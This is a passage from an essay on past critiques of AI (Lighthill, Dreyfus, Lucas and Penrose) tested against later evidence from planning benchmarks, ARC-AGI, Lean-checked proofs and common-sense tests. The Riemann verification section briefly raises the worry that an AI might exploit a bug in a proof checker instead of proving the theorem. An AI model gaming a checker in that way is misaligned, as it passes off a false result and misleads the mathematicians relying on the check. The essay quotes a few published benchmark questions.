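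Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but not consulted them. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight and not as an end in themselves. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities.

McCarthy answered that AI had its own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, which didn't depend on applications or brains. He also reported that most researchers expected to have to work out how to represent knowledge before machines could make much progress in acquiring it. Neural networks later learned how to represent knowledge while acquiring it. McCarthy criticised his own field too, including papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how, and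 inventors who oversold general schemes for intelligence.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, according to AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV*. The programme listing, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes Lighthill as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence with computers, "even the very largest". This claim is stronger than his forecast for the 20th century and has held up less well. In his notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy protested that Lighthill had not mentioned, let alone refuted, the view of AI as a study of intellectual mechanisms. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), he still objected to Lighthill's three categories and criticised Lam for accepting them.

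### What the report did to British funding

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and he supported work in categories A and C. Even so, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Some research continued, but the next major British effort came only after a review in September 1982, as part of the government's Alvey computing programme.

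Edinburgh had problems before the report. Its researchers were quarrelling over computer time and administrative work, and Gregory had left in 1970. Lam, who had sat on a government research board, thought the report had the most influence on people who hadn't read it. He wrote that board members who are unsure what to think behave like a jury and are grateful to anyone with a strong opinion.

The Lighthill report's effect outside Britain is much less clear. The US Congress restricted military research funding in 1973 because it worried about the Pentagon's influence on universities. Membership of SIGART, the US-based group for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Lighthill's pessimism probably slowed British research, but it is unlikely to be the main reason nobody had built a general learning system by 2000.

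### How learning avoided the explosion

A neural network with only 100 weights, each with ten possible settings, has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A program that tried them all would run into the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. Gradient training avoids the search by moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, and should turn 2 into 6. Its squared error is (2*w* − 6)², and the slope of that error is 4(2*w* − 6). If *w* starts at 1, the error is 16 and the slope is −16. Subtracting a tenth of the slope raises *w* to 2.6 and cuts the error to 0.64. The next step takes *w* to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. In a large network, *backpropagation* finds the slopes for all the weights with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. The computation per step therefore grows roughly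 in proportion to the number of weights, rather than exponentially.

Training is not guaranteed to find the best weights, but large networks usually reach good ones. They also need enormous numbers of examples, which ordinary text supplies, since a network can predict each next word and have its prediction checked against the actual one. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no separate training for each task. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Gato used a single set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

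Developers then began training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent, without human examples of reasoning. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches, which is close to what Sutherland had said was missing.

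Like Bar-Hillel, Lighthill was right that programs need a great deal of human knowledge but wrong to expect that people would have to supply it piece by piece. Combinatorial explosion remains a problem. A language model asked to plan 20 errands can suggest a good order or write a program to find one, but it can't check all 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

### Can language models plan?

The modern version of Lighthill's argument is that trained models only recombine what they have seen, so they cannot plan or deal with anything really new. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, and that they retrieve approximately right answers from their training. His claim was about the method of using models alone, since he thought they could still help with planning if a separate program checked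 their suggestions.

He and Karthik Valmeekam had helped create PlanBench, a set of planning tests, in 2022. In its best-known test, Blocksworld, the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Only one block can move at a time, and a program checks whether the plan works. In a "mystery" version, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and relations, but the logic stays the same. GPT-4 solved about a third of the 600 ordinary problems and fewer than 5 percent of the mystery ones. In a related study, 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan for an ordinary problem.

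In September 2024 Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, but only about 24 percent of a set of problems that needed at least 20 moves. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave models harder tasks based on an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the words still lowered the models' scores, though by less than in earlier tests.

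The claim that language models cannot plan therefore no longer holds. A model that only retrieved familiar plans should have done far worse on the disguised problems. Familiar wording does help models, but people also reason better about familiar situations than abstract ones.

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a related argument in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write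 less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help much.

Alex Lawsen replied that some of the tests were unfair. The river-crossing puzzle had no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that held three, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could write, and models did well on 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves. His first objection is clearly right, but his second doesn't explain the failures that began at around eight disks, which need only 255 moves. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests that summer and found that models still had trouble at about eight disks, but solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable puzzles.

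Small mistakes probably explain much of the collapse. Solving ten disks takes 1,023 moves, which few people could write out correctly. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of finishing without an error, and almost no chance with fifteen disks. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, gave the models the procedure, and had several copies vote on each move. They completed more than a million moves without an error. This doesn't explain why the models Apple tested wrote less as the puzzles got harder, but it suggests that they were unreliable at following long procedures rather than unable to reason.

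### New puzzles and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills and released a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The rules use only simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the test puzzles differ from the public ones.

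Solim LeGris and colleagues found that people averaged about 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. That December, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on a hidden set, and 87.5 percent with far more computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, which are provided for that purpose, but it still had to find new rules to solve the hidden ones.

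Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, and the average participant scored about 60 percent. The best models at first scored in the low single digits, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent. The claim that models cannot solve unfamiliar puzzles has clearly proved wrong on these two sets. The remaining objection is that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles for training, so each version becomes less unfamiliar to the models.

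ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People who had never seen the games could complete all of them, while every leading model tested at launch scored below 1 percent. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which compares the number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline to finish a level gets 1 percent for it. The launch scores show that the models of early 2026 were very inefficient at learning unfamiliar games, but developers have since released several generations of models. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to above the human average in less than a year.

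### Learning on the job

Lighthill doubted that anyone would soon build a general system that worked "in a learning or self-organising mode". Language models only partly fit that description. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, but the model can still learn from its input. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Its weights did not change, so it would retain none of this learning in a new session without those materials.

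Many products now save notes from earlier sessions and put them back into the model's input. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that these notes are a poor substitute for practice. He compared the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. Notes work much better for facts and preferences than for skills that are hard to put into words.

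Continuing to train the model causes a different problem, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and the second lesson quickly wiped out the first. This happens because the same weights store both lessons, and training on the second does nothing to protect the first. Developers can avoid it by mixing old examples with new ones, but that is expensive to do for every user and every day's work.

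Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried a more flexible approach in 2025. Their model wrote study notes about a new passage and then trained on them. This raised its score on questions about the passage, answered without access to the text, from about 33 to 47 percent. However, when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten broad abilities that they considered necessary for AGI, and gave it zero for storing new long-term memories. On that evidence, learning on the job was still a barrier at the end of 2025, although nobody had shown that neural networks could not overcome it.

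## Mathematical proof

Lighthill counted theorem proving among AI's disappointments in 1972, and Dreyfus had taken a similar view in 1965. Both were mostly judging the programs of their time. Other critics made a much stronger claim, that a theorem of logic prevents any computer from matching a human mathematician.

Dreyfus treated decidable and undecidable mathematics differently. A subject is *decidable* if some fixed procedure can tell, for every statement in it, whether a proof exists. The simplest kind of logic is decidable. A formula about three statements, each true or false, has 2³ = 8 cases, and a program can check them all. The Logic Theorist, an early program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a famous treatise on logic. Dreyfus pointed out that a program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics.

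Most of mathematics is undecidable. A program can still list all possible proofs, shortest first, and it will eventually reach any proof that exists. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and if there is no proof, the program may never stop. Dreyfus thought finding proofs took "intuition and calculation", so he grouped it with chess and Go.

The programs of 1965 gave Dreyfus little reason to think otherwise. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Herbert Gelernter's geometry program for a proof that, he said, the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem, about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, was elementary and that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but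 machines were not doing so by 1963.

In a volume written with colleagues, Lighthill explained why progress had stopped. Researchers had hoped to turn the completeness theorem, a result in logic, into a working method. The theorem guarantees that every conclusion that follows from a set of axioms in standard logic has a proof, so a long enough search will find one. The plan failed because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search. Lighthill saw a more modest use for computers in finishing proofs that leave a finite number of cases to check, and four years later Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem this way.

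In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture by pure search, after about eight days of computing. The conjecture concerns the axioms of Boolean algebra and had been open since the 1930s. The proof refuted the claim that a machine could never prove anything new, but it did not settle Lighthill's doubts about general theorem provers, because EQP handled only equations.

### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

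Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to a formal system that meets three conditions:

- A program can list its axioms and check its proofs.
- It can prove basic facts of arithmetic.
- It is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

Any such system leaves some statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel coded proofs as numbers, which let him write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". Suppose the system did prove G. It could then confirm, by arithmetic, that a proof of G exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which is exactly what G asserts, so G is true. (Gödel needed a slightly stronger condition to rule out a disproof. J. Barkley Rosser removed it in 1936 by using a different sentence.)

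John Lucas's 1961 argument uses this theorem in four steps:

1. If a person's mathematical ability were that of a computer, the arithmetical statements the person could prove would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The person is consistent and can do arithmetic, so F has a sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

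The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that mathematical insight must depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the main problem, which is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency, but it gives people no special way of knowing it either. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. But F would be a complete description of someone's mathematical ability, too complicated for anyone to tell by looking whether it was consistent.

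People can't rely on a feeling of certainty either. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that people give up a contradiction when they find one, whereas an inconsistent system proves every statement. But a program can also withdraw a statement when it finds a contradiction, and correcting mistakes doesn't guarantee that none remain.

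C. H. Whiteley made the same point in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that the sentence is true and say so without contradiction, but nobody would conclude that everyone else has a power of insight that Lucas lacks.

Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not think he had proved it.

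### Penrose's second version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid having to know in advance that the formal system F is consistent. He imagined a mathematician who supposes that F proves exactly what she can establish beyond doubt. She is confident that whatever she establishes in this way is true, so on that supposition F proves only truths. Adding the supposition to F gives a larger system, F*. By the same reasoning, F* proves only truths, so its Gödel sentence is true. But she has worked this out from F and the supposition, so F* should be able to prove that sentence, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. Penrose concluded that the supposition was false.

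David Chalmers found a flaw in this cleverer argument in 1995. The contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty that everything she is certain of is true. Any reasoner, machine or not, who holds that belief and can reason about it in enough detail will run into a contradiction. The argument therefore gives her a reason to doubt her own infallibility, but no particular reason to doubt that she is a computer. In 2018 Peter Koellner rebuilt the argument in a formal theory of truth and provability designed to avoid such contradictions, and found that the theory could not settle whether the mind is a machine.

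### Proposing and checking

The programs that overcame the practical barrier combine a language model, which suggests steps, with some way of rejecting bad ones. The most reliable way is to use a proof checker, and the most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language for precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean has a large library of mathematics called Mathlib.

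Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean defines *a* as even if there is a number *k* such that *a* = *k* + *k*. Given *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, the model must find a number that, added to itself, equals *a* + *b*. If it suggests *k* × *m*, Lean rejects the step with an error, and the model tries again. If it suggests *k* + *m*, Lean confirms that the two sides are equal and accepts the proof. The model can be wrong most of the time without Lean accepting a false proof.

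Good suggestions keep the search small. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has 50 possibilities, there are about 10³⁴ sequences to try. If the right step is always among the model's first two suggestions, there are about a million. The model learns from experience, much as AlphaGo's policy network did. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on proofs that Lean had accepted. In 2024, it and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

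By May 2026, the method was producing new mathematical results. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, summarised in The Brief (2026), reports that an agent of this kind solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem.

### What machines proved in 2026

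The first famous result of the year came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points arranged as a unit square give four such pairs, and four points arranged as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the model's proof that he was wrong.

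By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows this is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

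The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). In November, Tao reported that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI heavily to prove that a breakdown can happen even when no outside force acts on the fluid (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That proof also has a Lean version.

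The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating this number is off by at most about 1.1 million. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, published in Scientific American on 12 August, explained this. The article was accurate when it was published but out of date a hundred days later.

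On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks: the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, the code compiled, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described the formal statement, so nobody had tailored it to fit the proof. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

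The extra checkers were there because checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found several bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers during 2026, which led some people to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner wrote a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and this checker accepted the Riemann proof.

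An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. It constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly enough to preserve calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof.

A Lean file attached to a paper is weaker evidence if nobody has checked what it proves. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three papers without Lean code had to be retracted because of a sign error. According to a passage from the same post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of 290 Lean files did not state the main theorem of the paper they came with. OpenAI had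 not said that these files stated the main theorems.

### The claims after 2026

In practice, digital computers now do work that Dreyfus thought required intuition, including on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Lighthill was right that purely logical search would not be enough, but in mathematics too, programs learned heuristics for themselves.

The old complaint that machines never produce anything new no longer holds either. Credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can still be debated, since Alpöge steered the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean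 Communities* (2026) relays his view that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But people had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so even Claude's late suggestion was new.

None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose. A proof in Lean is a proof in a formal system, so Gödel's theorem never implied that a machine couldn't find it, and a program that blindly listed proofs would eventually reach it. Penrose did think that computers could not even simulate what mathematicians do, but he named no theorem that a computer would fail to prove. His argument therefore depends on its logic, to which there are strong objections. Mathematicians did not find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so if they do have a power that no computer can share, it was not enough for that problem in that time.

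P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Gödel asked John von Neumann a version of the question in a letter in 1956. It bears directly on Lighthill's explanation because proofs are easy to check. If the answer were yes, and the method were fast in practice, a computer could find any reasonably short proof without a combinatorial explosion. Most experts expect the answer to be no, in which case programs will still depend on good guesses, and success with one theorem will not guarantee success with the next.

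It is also unclear how well machines can choose what to work on. People posed all the famous problems that were solved in 2026, and had decided long before that the answers would matter. A solution can also be less useful than the search for it. In September Tao (2026) said that engineers already simulate fluids well without an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, and warned that a mostly AI-generated answer might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The Riemann proof came without a paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. Mathematicians are now trying to extract the ideas. A critic could reasonably say that no machine has yet opened up a new field that mathematicians consider worth pursuing, but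 mathematicians often take decades to agree on that.

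## Common sense

Dreyfus thought digital computers would reach an absolute limit with everyday problems, which, unlike mathematical problems, do not state everything the solver may assume.

Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse race. Bettors usually consider a horse's age, jockey and past results, and he granted that a machine restricted to those facts might beat the average tipster. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A machine would never finish examining every fact that might matter, because nobody can list them all, but if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Sampling the excluded facts at random would not help, because the machine would need a list to sample from.

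A machine given a rule for deciding which facts are relevant would need a second rule to apply the first, and so on, which is the same regress Dreyfus had described for planning programs. He thought people escape it because their needs guide them before they can state those needs. Someone feels vaguely dissatisfied, tries things, and often learns what the problem was only by solving it.

Papert had answered that people leave facts out too. He accused Dreyfus of using "intelligence" to mean superhuman intelligence when he argued that machines couldn't have it, and ordinary intelligence when he criticised real programs. He also noticed that Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, when a program with an index can go straight to the right one. But an index helps only if someone has filed the fact under the right heading, and few people would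 think to file a fact about goldenrod under racing.

Computers later did well at the races. In 1994 the gambler Bill Benter reported five years of successful betting with a program that estimated each horse's chances from a fixed set of variables, then combined its estimates with those implied by the public's odds. If people at the track knew about a quarrel and bet accordingly, the odds moved, so the program could benefit from facts it had no variable for. Few everyday problems have betting odds that a program could use in this way.

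### Two versions of the frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in getting programs to reason about actions using logic. Suppose a program knows that a block is red, that it is on a table, and that moving a block changes its location. After moving the block to the floor, the program can prove that the block is on the floor, but not that it is still red, because none of the program's premises rules out that moving a block changes its colour.

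The obvious remedy is to add a statement for every property that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 500 properties, that could take nearly 50,000 statements. The *frame problem*, in its original sense, is how to express what an action leaves unchanged without writing all these statements.

Logicians have largely solved this version. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to use one rule for each property. For example, a block is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was already red and the action didn't paint it another colour. This rule covers moving, lifting and every other action, so 500 rules can replace the 50,000 statements.

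Philosophers used the same name for the broader problem of how anyone can tell which of the things they know are relevant to a situation without examining each one. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

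Reiter's method doesn't help with this version. His rule for colour works because someone has already thought of everything that can change a block's colour. The rule gives a robot no way to tell whether colour matters.

### Writing the facts down

Bar-Hillel had dismissed a universal encyclopedia for machines as unrealistic, but the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build something close to one. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and in 1986 he estimated that the project would take about 350 person-years. Staff wrote everyday knowledge in a logical language, including facts too obvious for an ordinary encyclopedia.

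In one of Lenat's examples, a user searches for a picture of someone smiling, and Cyc finds one captioned "A man helping his daughter take her first step". Cyc connects the caption to smiling by combining several rules: parents love their children, a first step is an achievement, people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and happy people often smile.

Each new rule also gave Cyc more chains of reasoning to explore, most of them useless. This was the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had warned about. Cyc's engineers dealt with it by writing more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules, so the program rarely had to fall back on general search.

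Lenat hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn the rest mainly by reading, but people were still adding knowledge by hand decades later. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu estimates that it took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions. Cyc found some commercial uses, including in hospitals, but never became the general reasoner Lenat had in mind. His company published few results on public tests, so it is hard to tell how much common sense the assertions gave Cyc. Cyc is still the best evidence for Dreyfus's claim about method, since nobody has tried harder to supply common sense as written rules.

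### Levesque's test

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of whether a program had common sense. His best-known example is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque called such a pair a *Winograd schema*, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The program gets one sentence from each pair and has to identify what the pronoun refers to.

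*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the test seemed hard to pass by statistics alone. The sentences in a pair differ by only a word or two, so any clue that doesn't depend on those words favours the same answer both times and is wrong once. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for example, would get exactly half right. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve from simple facts about which words go together. He ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant, and a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. He thought a program would need to know something about sizes and containers to solve the remaining pairs.

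For several years the scores supported him. Six programs entered the only formal contest, in 2016, and the best answered 58 percent of 60 preliminary pronoun problems correctly, where guessing would get about half right. Most of the other programs contained just the knowledge needed for the published examples. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to beat chance on the original schemas scored 57.1 percent in 2018.

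Language models then learned, within about a year, to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. A model can replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare how probable the two sentences are. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large" is more probable than the version in which the suitcase is too large. By May 2019, a model with some extra training on pronouns scored 72.5 percent. In November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 percent, compared with about 95 percent for people, using a model they had trained further on tens of thousands of similar problems written by paid online workers.

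Levesque was right about the statistics he had in mind, such as comparing the number of search results for two phrases. He did not foresee how much a network could learn about trophies and suitcases by predicting missing words in a huge amount of text.

### Whether the models earned their scores

Some researchers had expected the test to fail. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was helping to develop it, that the test would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he led the work that reached 72.5 percent.

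One objection to the high scores is that the test still contained surface clues. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations alone could settle 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof because people repair roofs more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 percent, so these clues explain little of the 90 percent score.

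Leaked answers are a more serious worry, because the schemas had been online for years and hundreds of articles quote the trophy example. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) corrected for leakage, remaining clues and lenient scoring, the models' results dropped significantly. Sakaguchi's team had also built a harder set, WinoGrande, by removing problems that a simple program could solve from word associations. Their best model scored 79 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023. Kocijan and colleagues think many of WinoGrande's problems are flawed, so the remaining gap may be due as much to the questions as to the models.

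Kocijan and colleagues, who include several creators of the Winograd schema test, accept that programs have largely overcome it. They conclude that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence". This is fair, since a few hundred sentences about pronouns cover very little of what an adult knows. But the creators had chosen the test because they expected that any program able to pass it would have much broader knowledge. The paper's other evidence, in 2022, was that models often gave nonsensical answers and often couldn't explain their correct ones. Later models give far fewer nonsensical answers and explain their correct ones much better, so the case that models lack common sense now depends on newer tests.

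### Questions written to trick models

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. In one published example, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan while an egg cooks. The question gives some numbers and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice melts, though the numbers make the question look like an arithmetic problem.

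On the SimpleBench benchmark, each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy (Epoch AI, *SimpleBench*). The human baseline is 83.7 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in 2024, and by June 2026 the leader was Claude Fable with 81.9 percent, according to Doroshenko. Tabbit (2026), which collected the scores on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent, above the human baseline. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still describes people as ahead of every model, which is out of date.

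The lead is too small to mean much. Only nine people took the test, and Tabbit notes that each answered 25 questions. With 225 answers in total, chance alone could move the human average by about five points either way. The best person scored 95.4 percent. The standard instructions also include a useful hint that ordinary users wouldn't give, to choose "the most realistic answer". The best models of 2026 probably do about as well as an average person on this sort of question when they have some warning that it may be a trick.

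### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether someone who wants to get their car cleaned at a car wash 50 metres away should walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to 53 models ten times each. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times, while 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wrong all ten times. They usually explained that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. In one answer, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

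Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent correctly chose driving, which is fewer than one might expect. It was a quick online poll and some probably weren't paying attention, but Papert had also pointed out this sort of human failure.

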